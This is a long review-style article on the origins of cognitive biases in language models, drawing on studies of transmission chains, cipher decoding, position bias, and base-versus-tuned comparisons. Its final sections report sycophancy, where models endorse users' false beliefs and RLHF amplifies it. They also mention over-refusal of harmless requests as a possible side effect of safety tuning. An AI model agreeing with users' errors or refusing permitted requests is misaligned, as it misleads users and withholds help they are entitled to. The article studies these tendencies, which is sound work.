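Training an existing model further on chosen text takes less compute than changing its pretraining data. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) tested whether models can pick up an attitude from examples of the reactions it produces, using beliefs such as being worthless, lovable or capable. In six models, the results barely changed when the researchers removed the test items that most resembled the training material. Text can therefore pass on an outlook as well as particular phrases, as it would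 have to for a model to inherit a bias such as pessimism. The experiment doesn't show that ordinary web text has this effect during pretraining.

### Retelling stories

Text might also transmit a bias through what people choose to write about. Psychologists study such choices with transmission chains, a laboratory version of the telephone game in which each person retells the previous person's story. In *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) gave the January 2023 version of ChatGPT material from five earlier studies of people. It shortened each story, then shortened the result two more times. The researchers ran five chains for each study and recorded which details survived.

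| Details that survived more often | Compared with | Difference in share kept |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent with a gender stereotype | Inconsistent with it | 6 points |
| Negative | Positive | 12 points |
| Social | Non-social | 32 points |
| Related to a threat | Other negative or neutral | 52 points |

In the story behind the second row, a girl flies to Australia, sits near a man with a nasty cold and gets a free upgrade to business class. She also sees a man taking an old woman's bag, which could be help or theft. The model mostly interpreted such ambiguous details negatively. The threat study used statements about a running shoe, including a warning that its strap could cause sprained ankles. The fifth study used invented creation myths, and the model favoured negative, social and biologically strange details, as people do.

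Acerbi and Stubbersfield argue that humans evolved a preference for bad news because overlooking a threat is usually more harmful than overlooking a benefit, which is the reasoning of error management theory. A language model has no such evolutionary history, so they conclude that its bias can only come from its training material, which people with that preference wrote and passed on. If they are right, the theory can explain a model's bias even though the model never faced the harms that produced the bias in humans.

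The experiments don't establish that this behaviour came from human text. ChatGPT had already been trained with RLHF, and there was no base model for comparison, so raters who liked summaries with warnings could have produced the same result. Keeping the warning is a bias only if all details are equally worth keeping, and the task may have made warnings more useful. The shoe statements were supposed to help a friend decide whether to buy, and a risk of injury matters more to a buyer than an unpleasant smell.

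ChatGPT also showed the bias earlier than people did, which bears on where the bias came from. People in the original stereotype study at first kept more of the details that contradicted the stereotype, and favoured consistent details only later in the chain. ChatGPT favoured consistent details from the first summary. Acerbi and Stubbersfield suggest that human biases can act separately on attention, memory and retelling, while a model's bias comes only from its training material. If so, ChatGPT would have learned the bias from text that human retelling had already shaped.

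Later models do not reliably favour bad news. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) had Gemini 3.0 Flash relay posts about a career change through 100 steps, asking it each time to share the important parts with the next AI agent. On a scale from 1 (very negative) to 7 (very positive), posts full of disgust rose from 1.0 to 4.1 and angry posts from 1.3 to 2.2, while joyful posts stayed near 7. After the 100 steps, 96% of anxious posts were still mainly anxious, but this fell to 27% when the model then wrote for a human reader, and most of the rest became hopeful. Ghafouri and Ferrara suspect that training to be helpful is responsible.

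The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because the 2023 stories mixed good and bad events that competed for space, while each of these posts expressed a single emotion. But a preference that changes with the intended reader cannot be a fixed copy of what human writers tend to keep. Other studies of summaries and chains don't show a simple preference for bad news either. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), the most common change when models summarized Amazon reviews was from positive to neutral, although this may only reflect how many reviews are positive. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) cites chains in which models, unlike people, strongly preferred factual information.

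### When people write differently from how they choose

An inherited bias may not match human behaviour, because people's writing records that behaviour unevenly. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked ten models how it would feel to win or lose sums between £0.20 and £12, on a scale from −50 to 50. People rate gains and losses about equally in this task, but when choosing between gambles they typically weight losses about twice as heavily as gains. When shown one outcome at a time, eight of the nine tuned models rated gains as more intense than equal losses, and the ninth gave mixed results.

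Marks and Vollberg found the same asymmetry in a base model, Llama 3.1 405B, which they tested because tuning might have caused the asymmetry by teaching models to be cheerful. The model's fitted ratings were 41 for winning £5 and −32 for losing it. They propose that the source is human language, in which positive emotion words are more common than negative ones, even though bad events tend to affect people more strongly than good ones. If so, the model inherited a pattern in human writing that is the opposite of the bias in human judgment.

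The evidence for this is thin, as they acknowledge. It comes from one base model in an earlier dataset with slightly different prompts, and the asymmetry appeared in only 62% of its simulated participants. They did not measure the training text. The pattern also weakened or disappeared in most cases when the two models chosen for further tests could compare several outcomes. But the proposal shows why a reversal is not enough to rule out inheritance, which depends on the direction of the bias in the text, and researchers rarely measure that.

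### The same questions in three languages

If models inherit biases from text, their biases might change with the language of the question. In *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models*, Grander, Mosub and Kordova (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash three questions in English, Hebrew and Russian. They also asked 169 people, who chose their own language. One question was whether "yes" or "no" is the more common word, which tests the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Based on large text collections, the correct answer is "no" in English and Hebrew but "yes" in Russian.

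| Correct answers | English | Hebrew | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 28% | 67% | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 3% | 84% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 19% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34% | 98% | 30% |

Gemini's results rise and fall with those of the human speakers, as inheritance predicts. In Russian, however, GPT-4o and Claude were nearly always right where most people were wrong. The models also did not simply copy the answer from their training text. In the English collection, "no" is 13 times as common as "yes", yet two of the three models made the most errors in English. In Russian, the two words are nearly equally common.

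The question also differs slightly between languages. The usual Hebrew word for "no" also means "not", which makes its frequency easier to guess. A model that leaned towards "yes" in both English and Russian would be wrong in one and right in the other, even though its bias was the same in both. That could explain much of the contrast in GPT-4o's and Claude's scores.

Another question was which passengers an airline agent must check to enforce a rule about passports. People often look only for cases that fit such a rule, a form of confirmation bias. Claude and Gemini gave the correct answer at least 93% of the time in every language. GPT-4o was correct about 85% of the time in English and 88% in Hebrew, but only 45% in Russian. The people who answered in Russian did best, with 49% correct compared with 19% in English and 29% in Hebrew. If GPT-4o had learned this error from the speakers of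 each language, Russian should have been its best language instead of its worst. But the human groups were small samples of volunteers and may have differed in education or age as well as language.

Grander and colleagues decline to attribute the differences simply to training data, partly because the prompts told the models to rely on general reasoning. That reason is weak because an instruction cannot remove what a model has learned. A better reason is that changing the language also changes how the tokenizer splits words, how much training the model has had in that language and what tuning data was used. GPT-4o's errors in Russian may come from weaker logical skills in that language rather than from a bias in Russian writing.

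### Believable conclusions

Errors in logic provide some of the earliest evidence that base models have human-like biases. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) tested people and models on three kinds of reasoning problem, including syllogisms, which are short arguments with two premises and a conclusion. One example of a faulty syllogism is that all flowers need water, roses need water, and therefore roses are flowers. The conclusion is true but does not follow, since the same reasoning would "prove" that dogs are flowers. The believability of a conclusion affected both people's and models' judgments of whether it followed. Itzhak and colleagues cite this work as a sign that such biases exist before tuning.

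A model could acquire belief bias from text in two ways. It could copy the mistakes of people who accept bad arguments for conclusions they like. Or it could learn, correctly, that arguments with believable conclusions are more often valid, and use believability as a clue when it cannot follow the logic. The second way doesn't require any writer to have reasoned badly, because people mostly argue for things that are true and often quote an absurd conclusion to expose a faulty argument.

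Suppose that 90% of the arguments with believable conclusions in the training text are valid, but only 50% of those with unbelievable conclusions are. Suppose also that the model's own check of the logic is right 70% of the time, and that this check judges an argument invalid. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the argument is valid are the odds before the check multiplied by 0.3/0.7. For a believable conclusion, the odds fall from 9 to 1 to about 3.9 to 1, a probability of 79%. For an unbelievable one, the probability is 30%. If the check were right 99% of the time, the two probabilities would be 8% and 1%. The bias would therefore shrink from 49 percentage points to 7 as the model got better at logic, even if the training text stayed the same.

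Results from newer models fit this second account reasonably well. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) measured the gap in accuracy between syllogisms where logic and belief agree and those where they conflict. The gap was 47 percentage points for Llama 3.2 3B, but less than one point for Gemini 2.5 Flash and gpt-oss-20B, which made almost no errors on either kind. Skill only partly explains the gap, because Llama 3.3 70B had a gap of 32 points while the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B had one of 13. These two models come from the same developer and probably share much of their training text, so text alone does not determine the size of the bias either.

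A bias is inherited if the model copies it from people's faulty arguments. It is emergent if the model would develop it even from text in which nobody reasons badly, because it then comes from using true regularities to predict the next word. To tell which kind a bias is, researchers would need to remove the faulty arguments from a corpus, keep the believable conclusions and retrain the model.

Neither route explains OLMo's scores in the cross-tuning experiment. Its released version reversed the human bias on valid arguments but scored 0.53, in the human direction, on invalid ones. A general tendency to trust believable conclusions should move both scores in the same direction, so the test may be measuring something else about how OLMo answers.

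## Which biases come from next-word prediction and from the network's design?

A model may have learned belief bias from the faulty human arguments in its training text, so this bias cannot easily show whether a model can develop a bias without human errors to learn from. Tasks where human writing contains no such errors to copy, such as decoding a simple cipher, give clearer evidence.

### The pull of likely text

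In a shift cipher, every letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 13, known as rot-13, turns "owl" into "bjy". Online forums use rot-13 to hide spoilers, so web text contains many examples. Decoding is mechanical, and each message has one correct solution, even if it sounds odd. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted that models would still do better when the solution is a likely piece of text. Autoregression means predicting each word from the words before it.

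They started with 100 sentences from a news service, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" Replacing some words with unlikely ones gave "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?", and shuffling the result gave "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" GPT-4 decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences from rot-13 but only 13% of the shuffled ones. Its accuracy on other mechanical tasks followed the same pattern:

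| Task | Likely answer | Unlikely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Decode rot-13 | 51% | 13% |
| Put a reversed sentence back in order | 97% | 53% |
| Translate from Pig Latin | 83% | 28% |
| Swap "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | 83% | 2% |
| Join the first letters of seven words | 76% | 67% |

In the fourth task the unlikely answers also had unlikely inputs, although further experiments suggested that the output mattered more.

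McCoy and colleagues then changed single words, so that the sentence about the bridge ended in "owl", but GPT-4 wrote "own". Across such sentences, GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 both gave the more likely version more often than the correct one.

Bayes' rule explains why. The probability of a solution, given the coded text, is proportional to

P(coded text | solution) × P(solution).

The second factor makes no difference to a perfect decoder, because the first is zero for every wrong solution, but it can decide an imperfect decoder's answer. Suppose that "own" is 1,000 times as likely as "owl" after "a bridge of their". If the model's reading of "bjy" favours "owl" by only 9 to 1, "own" is still more probable overall, by about 111 to 1. If the reading favours "owl" by 10,000 to 1, "owl" is more probable by 10 to 1. The probability of the text therefore matters most where the model is worst at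 decoding. GPT-4 could barely decode a shift of 10, and its answers were often famous sayings. It turned a sentence about a university professor into the opening of Hamlet's soliloquy.

Favoring likely sentences is a good policy for predicting web text, since a sentence that seems to end in "their owl" usually contains a typo for "their own". It is a bias only in the decoding task, where the likelihood of the sentence should not affect the answer.

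How common a task is also affects accuracy. GPT-4 decoded 82% of shift-cipher sentences with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2. In a large sample of web text, the three most common shifts were 1, 3 and 13. GPT-4 sorted 80% of word lists correctly into alphabetical order but only 32% into reverse order, which was mentioned about 150 times less often in the sample. Ascending and descending order for numbers are about equally common in text, and GPT-4 sorted 82% and 80% of those lists correctly.

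These effects depend on human text, because the corpus determines which sentences and tasks are common. But the people who posted rot-13 hints did not turn "owls" into "owns", and anyone who can shift letters by one and by three can shift them by two. Removing human decoding errors from the corpus would leave both effects in place, so they are emergent under the counterfactual test set out earlier.

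### Does training for reasoning remove it?

If the prediction objective causes models' bias toward likely text, training on a different objective might weaken it. OpenAI's reasoning model o1, released in 2024, was an early test case. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, found that its accuracy on shift ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely.

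How common a task was mattered much less. On the original tests, o1 did about as well on rare versions as on common ones, but the gap returned when the tests were made harder. For example, o1 was better at sorting words alphabetically than in reverse when every word began with "i". Some gaps appeared only in the amount of reasoning. The model scored 100% when joining the first letters of words and 99.9% when joining the second letters, but it used far more text to reason about the second letters.

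McCoy and colleagues suggest two ways likely text could still affect a reasoning model. It could influence the wording of each step, or which line of reasoning the model accepts, because a plausible answer looks more correct. Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, reported behavior resembling the second. When they asked the reasoning model QwQ-32B to decode nonsense words, it repeatedly flagged its own output as possibly wrong because the result was not English, and it ran out of space before giving a final answer. DeepSeek-R1 flagged its output for the same reason on the one such message they tried, but decoded it correctly.

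In Musawi and Lu's main results, GPT-4o decoded all 25 texts made of English words with a shift of 3, but only 28% of those made of nonsense words. They attribute the difference to memorized pairs of words and codes. That is less convincing for a shift of 6, which is rare online, because GPT-4o still decoded 80% of the English texts and 40% of the nonsense. Another possible explanation is that the model tends to output real words. Encoding helps to separate the two explanations, because the correct output is gibberish whether or not the input is English. With a shift of 3, GPT-4o encoded 64% of the English texts and 4% of the nonsense, which suggests memorized pairs. With a shift of 6, it encoded none of either kind correctly. Memory may therefore account for the encoding gap, while a tendency to output real words accounts for at least part of the decoding gap.

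GPT-4o could also write a program for the cipher that gave the right answer every time it ran, even when the model's own answer was wrong. *Embers of Autoregression* claims only that unlikely answers are harder for a model than likely ones, which can't be detected on a task the model always gets right. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) found that a prompt with an explicit strategy improved accuracy most on the uncommon shifts, which fits the idea that a model guesses from frequency less when it is better at the task.

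### Common numbers and favoured answers

The same bias affects single words and numbers. In one example, GPT-4 correctly counted 30 letters but also answered 30 when there were 29. To rule out number size as the cause, McCoy and colleagues chose numbers that were at least twice as common in text as the two on either side. Both models counted far more accurately when the correct total was one of these common numbers than when it was a neighbouring number.

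People also round their estimates, which is one reason numbers such as 30 are so common in text. A model trained on text without rounding might not favour 30. The next-word prediction objective leads the model to fall back on a common number when the count is uncertain, but which number it favours comes from human habits.

A model's preference for certain answers is easiest to measure when the question gives no information about the answer. In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) gave three small models random strings of letters and asked which of the 26 possible alphabet shifts, including zero, had produced them. All three models favoured some shifts over others. Google's two Gemma 3 models mostly chose from a few shifts, most of them small, while Meta's Llama 3.2 3B spread its answers more widely and tended towards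 larger shifts. The larger Gemma model strongly favoured a single shift, which Cheng and colleagues connect with Julius Caesar's use of a shift of 3.

They regard all shifts as equally plausible for a random string. But if most ciphers in circulation use a shift of 3, then 3 is a sensible guess without other evidence. The preferences also need not come from text prediction alone. Networks with random weights already favour some words, as described earlier, and these models were tuned as assistants, which can add other preferences.

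Whatever the source, the correction is the same. In the statistical model that Cheng and colleagues use, an answer's log-odds are

y = u + δ + noise,

where u is the model's standing preference and δ is the evidence in the question. If the question is blank or meaningless, δ is zero, and averaging y over many such questions gives an estimate of u. Subtracting u from the log-odds on a real question leaves the evidence. In terms of probabilities, this means dividing each answer's probability by its probability on a blank question and rescaling the results to add up to 1.

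Suppose a model gives option A 40% and option C 60% when the question is blank, and 45% and 55% when the question is real. Its uncorrected answer is C. Dividing the second pair by the first gives weights of 0.45/0.40 = 1.125 for A and 0.55/0.60 = 0.917 for C. Rescaled to sum to 100%, these give A 55%, so the corrected answer is A. Researchers also call this correction "calibration", although it concerns favoured labels rather than whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy.

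The correction assumes that the preference is the same for every question, and Cheng and colleagues tested their method on language models only with questions that contained no evidence. The correction also can't show where the preference came from, because it removes a preference learned from exam papers as readily as one that arose in an untrained network. If the favoured answer is more often right, removing the preference makes the model less accurate.

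A favoured answer can also distort a test of a human bias. Cheng and colleagues applied their method to questions about social groups whose only justified answer is "unknown". The smallest Gemma model often split most of its probability between the stereotyped answer and its opposite, so its bias score could be near zero even though it was making unsupported guesses.

### Why position matters

Models often use information at the beginning and end of a long input better than information in the middle, a pattern known as "lost in the middle". This is partly due to how the network passes information between words. In each layer, attention updates each word's internal state with a weighted average of word states. Causal masking limits that average to the word itself and the words before it.

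In a three-word input where each word spreads its attention evenly over itself and the words before it, each word contributes a third of the last word's state after one layer. In the second layer, the last word also draws on the second word's state, half of which came from the first word. This increases the first word's share, as in the proof by Wu and colleagues described earlier.

Real networks also have residual connections, which carry each word's old state forward and add the output of the layer to it. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* models this as a fixed mixture of old state and attention. If each contributes half, the three words' shares of the last word's state are:

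| Layers | Masking only | Masking and residual connections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.17, 0.17, 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.61, 0.28, 0.11 | 0.32, 0.24, 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.79, 0.18, 0.04 | 0.45, 0.25, 0.30 |

In this calculation, which uses no text, masking alone makes the shares decline from the first word to the last. With residual connections added, the last word keeps much of its own state, and the middle word has the smallest share after two layers.

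Position encoding, the part of the design that tells the network where each word stands, adds another influence. One kind lowers the attention score in proportion to distance, so that a word's weight within a layer shrinks by a factor of about e^(−m) for each step back. Over several layers, this competes with the growing influence of early words. In the analysis by Wu and colleagues, which leaves out residual connections, influence peaks at a distance of about

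x = t / (e^m − 1)

words back, where t is the number of layers. With m = 0.1, the peak is 19 words back in a network of two layers and 228 words back in one of 24. A steeper penalty favours recent words, and greater depth favours early ones. A more common method, rotary position encoding (RoPE), has a similar but weaker effect.

Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, combined the effects of masking, residual connections and position encoding. They estimated how strongly each layer of a trained model mixes old states with attention, then compared the predicted and measured influence of each position in 30 combinations of model and dataset. The average mismatch was 0.09, compared with 0.62 when they left out residual connections. They also proved that, in their model, a fixed mixture only delays the dominance of the first word.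 The third row of the table shows the first word starting to dominate.

Because these estimates come from trained models, they can't show that the pattern existed before training. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* measured it in a 24-layer Qwen2 network with random weights, and removing RoPE barely changed it. The pattern kept the same overall shape in the fully trained network, with added spikes at the boundaries between documents.

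However, the paper does not claim that its measure of influence predicts how accurately a model retrieves a fact. *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers* (2026) adds that masking and residual connections have not been proved to produce the pattern in every case. For example, early words dominate only if their effects do not cancel out across inputs and layers.

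### Training without human text

Wu and colleagues trained small networks on artificial data to find out how the design affects accuracy. Each input contained eight items, each followed by a label, and then a query from the same category as at least one item. The network had to give the matching label. The items were random points from artificial clusters, and the matching item was equally likely to be in any position, so the data gave the network no reason to favour any position.

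The researchers tested for position bias by putting identical items in two positions, switching which one had the correct label, and comparing the networks' accuracy. The networks favoured earlier positions, and adding layers strengthened this bias with every kind of position encoding. Encodings that favour nearby words weakened it. Since the training data contained neither human writing nor a preferred position, the bias must have come from the networks' design and the way they learned.

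But these networks did not show the "lost in the middle" pattern. It appeared only in a second experiment, in which the matching item was always first or last during training and the network had a position encoding. With causal masking and no position encoding, the network learned to favour the first position but not the last.

This seems to conflict with the finding that an untrained network already favours both ends. But the two studies measured different things, and Wu and colleagues trained networks that had only attention layers followed by a small classifier. A reasonable reading is that the design makes some positions more influential from the start, and the training data then affect how much this influences the answers.

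### A similar curve with a different cause

People also remember the beginning and end of a list of words better than the middle. Psychologists usually attribute the advantage of the first words (primacy) to rehearsal, since people have more time to repeat them, and the advantage of the last words (recency) to short-term memory. Counting backwards for half a minute before recalling the list removes the recency advantage but not the primacy advantage.

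A language model does not rehearse a list, and its input does not fade over time. The artificial networks had never processed a sentence, so they could not have inherited primacy from human writers. Even a close match to a human bias is therefore weak evidence that a model inherited it. Adding irrelevant text after a list might also weaken a model's recency, much as distraction does in people, but in the model this would happen because the filler occupies the last positions.

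Human text may still contribute to position bias in full-size models. Writers often put their main points at the beginning and end of a document, and the second experiment by Wu and colleagues shows that a network can learn such a pattern. Herasimchyk and colleagues cite evidence that position biases persist when the input's words are scrambled. The meaning of a particular passage therefore can't explain these biases, but a model could have learned from ordinary documents to favour the beginning and end, and then done the same with scrambled text.

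Researchers can separate the two sources by changing the data while keeping the network the same, or by changing the mask, depth or position encoding while keeping the data the same. For a full-size language model, the first test would require retraining on documents rearranged so that useful information is equally common in every part of a document, which would be far more expensive than the experiments with eight items.

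Anchoring needs a similar test. Song and colleagues describe anchoring in language models as early inputs having too much influence on later reasoning, which causal masking could also cause. Researchers could move the anchor to different places in the prompt without changing its wording. If the anchor's effect changes with its position, the network's design is probably contributing. If the effect stays the same, position bias is a poor explanation, and anchored estimates in human text become a more likely one.

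## Which biases come from tuning by feedback and reward?

Tuning does not change a network's design or its pretraining text. If researchers can get comparable answers from a base model and its tuned version, any difference between the two should therefore come from the instruction data, the ratings or the reward.

### Three biases before and after tuning

Before their cross-tuning experiment, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) made this simpler comparison in *Instructed to Bias*, testing base and tuned models from the GPT-3, T5 and Mistral families for the decoy effect, the certainty effect and belief bias.

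The decoy effect is a shift in preference towards an option when a worse version of it is added. Suppose one phone costs $130 and has a quality rating of 40, and another costs $350 and has a rating of 60. A third phone, at $440 with a rating of 50, is worse than the $350 phone on both price and quality, but better than the $130 phone on quality. Adding it should not change the choice between the other two, yet it draws people towards the $350 phone. The researchers wrote such choices for frying pans, phones, cars and real estate, with a decoy that resembled either the cheaper or the more expensive product.

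For the certainty effect, one version of the question offers a 20% chance of $4,000 or a 25% chance of $3,000. The other offers an 80% chance of $4,000 or $3,000 for certain. People tend to take the $4,000 gamble when both options are risky but switch to the $3,000 when it is certain. An ordinary dislike of risk can't explain the switch. If u(x) is the value a person places on x dollars and u(0) = 0, that person should take the $4,000 gamble in the risky version when

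0.20u(4,000) > 0.25u(3,000).

Multiplying both sides by four gives 0.80u(4,000) > u(3,000), which is the condition for preferring an 80% chance of $4,000 to a sure $3,000 in the other version. A person's preference should therefore be the same in both versions, however much they value each extra dollar. This makes the test fairer than one that counts every sure choice as biased.

In the belief bias tests, the models judged arguments about real things, such as diamonds and gems, and arguments of the same form about invented things, such as "zint" and "thade". The bias score is the share of answers that pick a target option when the biasing element is present, minus the share that do so when it is absent. Here the target is the logically correct answer, and the biasing element is a conclusion whose believability points towards that answer.

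In the table, davinci is the GPT-3 base model, davinci-002 adds instruction tuning and davinci-003 adds RLHF.

| Model | Certainty effect | Belief bias, valid | Belief bias, invalid | Decoy, cheaper target | Decoy, expensive target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 | −0.17 | −0.15 |
| davinci-002 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.55 | −0.08 | −0.13 |
| davinci-003 | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.65 | 0.08 | −0.02 |
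| T5 | 0.09 | −0.03 | 0.03 | −0.15 | 0.02 |
| Flan-T5 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.20 | −0.18 |
| Mistral | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.03 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.31 | −0.03 | 0.24 |

The certainty effect and belief bias were stronger after tuning in all three families, although the increase in T5's certainty score was not statistically significant. Mistral-Instruct had only instruction tuning, so these biases can increase without training on ratings. Such training may strengthen the certainty effect further, since it rose from 0.24 in davinci-002 to 0.67 in davinci-003. However, OpenAI has not published all the differences between those two models.

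The decoy results are less consistent, and some of the scores do not measure a decoy effect. Davinci nearly always chose the last option, whatever it was. Flan-T5 chose the more expensive product almost every time even without a decoy, so adding one could hardly make it do so more often. When the decoy was even more expensive, Flan-T5 sometimes chose the decoy, which produced the score of −0.18.

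The researchers also had to question the two kinds of model differently. Tuned models wrote their answers. For base models, the researchers compared the probabilities of the possible answers, correcting for how probable each answer was after the word "Answer:" alone. They then added a few unrelated examples, such as a choice between a white shirt and a black one, to the prompt to show the format. With these examples, the Mistral base model's certainty score rose from 0.03 to 0.31, about the same as the tuned version's score without examples. The other base models' scores stayed low. Itzhak and colleagues left open whether the biases originate in pretraining, in tuning or in both.

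### Doing nothing and answering "no"

Chat models have two biases in moral advice that people show more weakly or not at all. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, documented both in four studies. They first gave 22 dilemmas to several models and to a representative sample of 285 people in the US. The models were GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the chat version of Llama 3.1, according to Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*. Nine dilemmas set self-interest against the good of a group, such as whether to save water in a drought. The other 13 set costs and benefits against a moral rule, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide.

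In the moral dilemmas, the models usually endorsed inaction, and did so more than people. Psychologists call this omission bias, a preference for harm from inaction over harm from action. Dolan reports that it appeared whether or not the action broke a moral rule, so obedience to rules does not explain it.

In the group dilemmas, such as one about a job that you hate but that helps many people, the models were more altruistic than people, but mainly when altruism required no action. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, the models chose the altruistic option 99.25% of the time on average in those cases, and about half the time when it required action. People chose it about half the time in both cases.

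Calling a preference for inaction a bias assumes that the outcome should decide the matter, which many moral philosophers deny. The other bias, a lean towards answering "no", violates a weaker standard, that advice shouldn't depend on how someone words the question. In their second study, with 474 people, Cheung and colleagues found this lean in most of the models' responses to moral dilemmas, but not in people's. GPT-4o was the exception among the models, according to a preprint of the work, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*.

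To separate caution from a habit of saying "no", a researcher has to ask about both the action and its omission. Suppose a model answers "no" 80% of the time when asked whether to quit a job and 60% of the time when asked whether to stay. It advises staying 80% of the time on the first question and 40% on the second, an average of 60%. It answers "no" an average of 70% of the time. A researcher who asked only about quitting would see the 80% and could not tell how much of it came from each bias.

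The third study used everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and compared the models with another 491 people. Answers to the two wordings differed by 4.6 percentage points in people and by 9.8 to 33.7 points in the models, according to 404 Media.

In their last study, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1: the base model, the chat version, and Centaur, which was tuned on data from psychology experiments. Only the chat version showed strong omission and yes–no biases. The researchers concluded that the biases probably come from tuning models to be chatbots.

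Centaur makes this more informative than an ordinary before-and-after comparison. A base model that answered almost at random would show neither bias, but Centaur had learned to answer experimental questions, so its results suggest that the biases come from something specific to chat tuning rather than from tuning in general. However, Centaur had learned from people's choices, which could have removed a lean towards "no" already in the base model. Chat tuning also usually combines instruction data with ratings, and the comparison does not show which of them matters. Training against harmful advice is a plausible cause of the preference for inaction, as it is of refusals of harmless requests, but the study did not test it.

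### What makes up a "no"

A model that answers "no" to a yes-or-no question could be favouring the word, its position on the page or the negative verdict. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separated these possible biases in 1.35 million trials, using 20 moral dilemmas and ten newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

Each model answered questions about approving and opposing the same course of action, with "yes" printed first in some prompts and "no" first in others. Let d₁ be the pull towards "yes" when "yes" comes first and d₂ the pull when "no" comes first, both on a scale from −1 to 1. Then

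pull of the word = (d₁ + d₂)/2 and pull of the position = (d₁ − d₂)/2.

For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, d₁ was −0.91 and d₂ was about −0.49. The model therefore had a bias of 0.70 towards the word "no" and a further bias of 0.21 towards whichever word came last.

This calculation still cannot distinguish a preference for a word from a preference for a verdict. Huang therefore replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, and varied their meaning and order. Sonnet 4.5 then had almost no preference for either verdict. By contrast, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, without reasoning, favoured the affirmative verdict by 0.42 with neutral labels, whether that meant approving of the action or opposing it. A standard test would have missed this preference because the model's shift on ordinary yes-or-no questions was only −0.08.

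Reasoning reduced some of these effects. It moved Sonnet 4.5's overall shift 0.70 closer to zero. At higher reasoning settings, Luna's overall shift hardly changed, but its pull towards the affirmative verdict fell from 0.42 to 0.22.

When the models could state their decisions in their own words, they nearly always chose one course of action. These decisions, as classified by a separate model, closely matched the models' numerical ratings of the two courses, with a median correlation of 0.87. Much of the yes–no bias therefore seems to arise when the models have to fit a fairly stable judgment into a one-word answer.

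Models also lean towards "no" outside moral dilemmas. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models favoured "no" whether it meant agreement or disagreement. In English, replacing neutral A and B answers with "yes" and "no" increased the number of negative answers by 31% to 203%, depending on the model.

These results make the Llama comparison harder to interpret. The yes–no bias in the chat version could be a learned tendency to favor one word, a position bias that became visible once the model answered in a fixed format, or a mixture of both. As the previous section explained, position bias can come from the network's design, so a bias that appears only after tuning may still have more than one source.

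### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is a tendency to endorse the user's beliefs even when they are false. Raters contribute to it by preferring answers that agree with the user, and optimization can turn their mild preference into a strong tendency in the model. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out how much the raters and the optimization each contribute in an idealized version of RLHF.

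In that version, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Here r is the answer's reward, and β measures how strongly training favours high rewards over staying close to the original model. If every answer that endorses the user's mistake earns the same reward, and every answer that corrects it earns another, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(β × gap), where the gap is the reward for agreeing minus the reward for correcting.

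The gap comes from the raters. A standard reward model sets it to the log-odds that a rater prefers the agreeing answer. If raters prefer it 60% of the time, the gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, and training multiplies the odds by 1.5^β. The effect also depends on how often the model agreed before training:

| Agreement before training | β = 1 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 39% | 76% |
| 2% | 3% | 13% |

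If raters had no preference, the multiplier would be 1 for any β, so in this account optimization amplifies a bias in the reward but can't create one. The raters' 60% preference is rater-borne, and any exaggeration of it is emergent. Training also changes a model little if it almost never agrees with mistakes, because there are few agreeing answers to reinforce.

The reward can favour correction on average even when a majority of raters prefer agreement. Suppose raters prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine-tenths of comparisons, but only 1% of the time in the remaining tenth, where agreeing would be dangerous. They prefer agreement 54% of the time overall, but the average log-odds are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, which favours correction.

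Stronger optimization can reverse whether training raises or lowers agreement. Suppose all corrections receive a reward of 1, while 90% of agreeing answers receive 0 and the other 10% receive 4. Agreeing answers receive less on average, and weak optimization (β = 0.2) lowers agreement from 30% to 28%. With stronger optimization (β = 1), the few agreeing answers with very high rewards outweigh the rest, and agreement rises to 50%. The average reward therefore reliably predicts the direction of the change only when optimization is weak.

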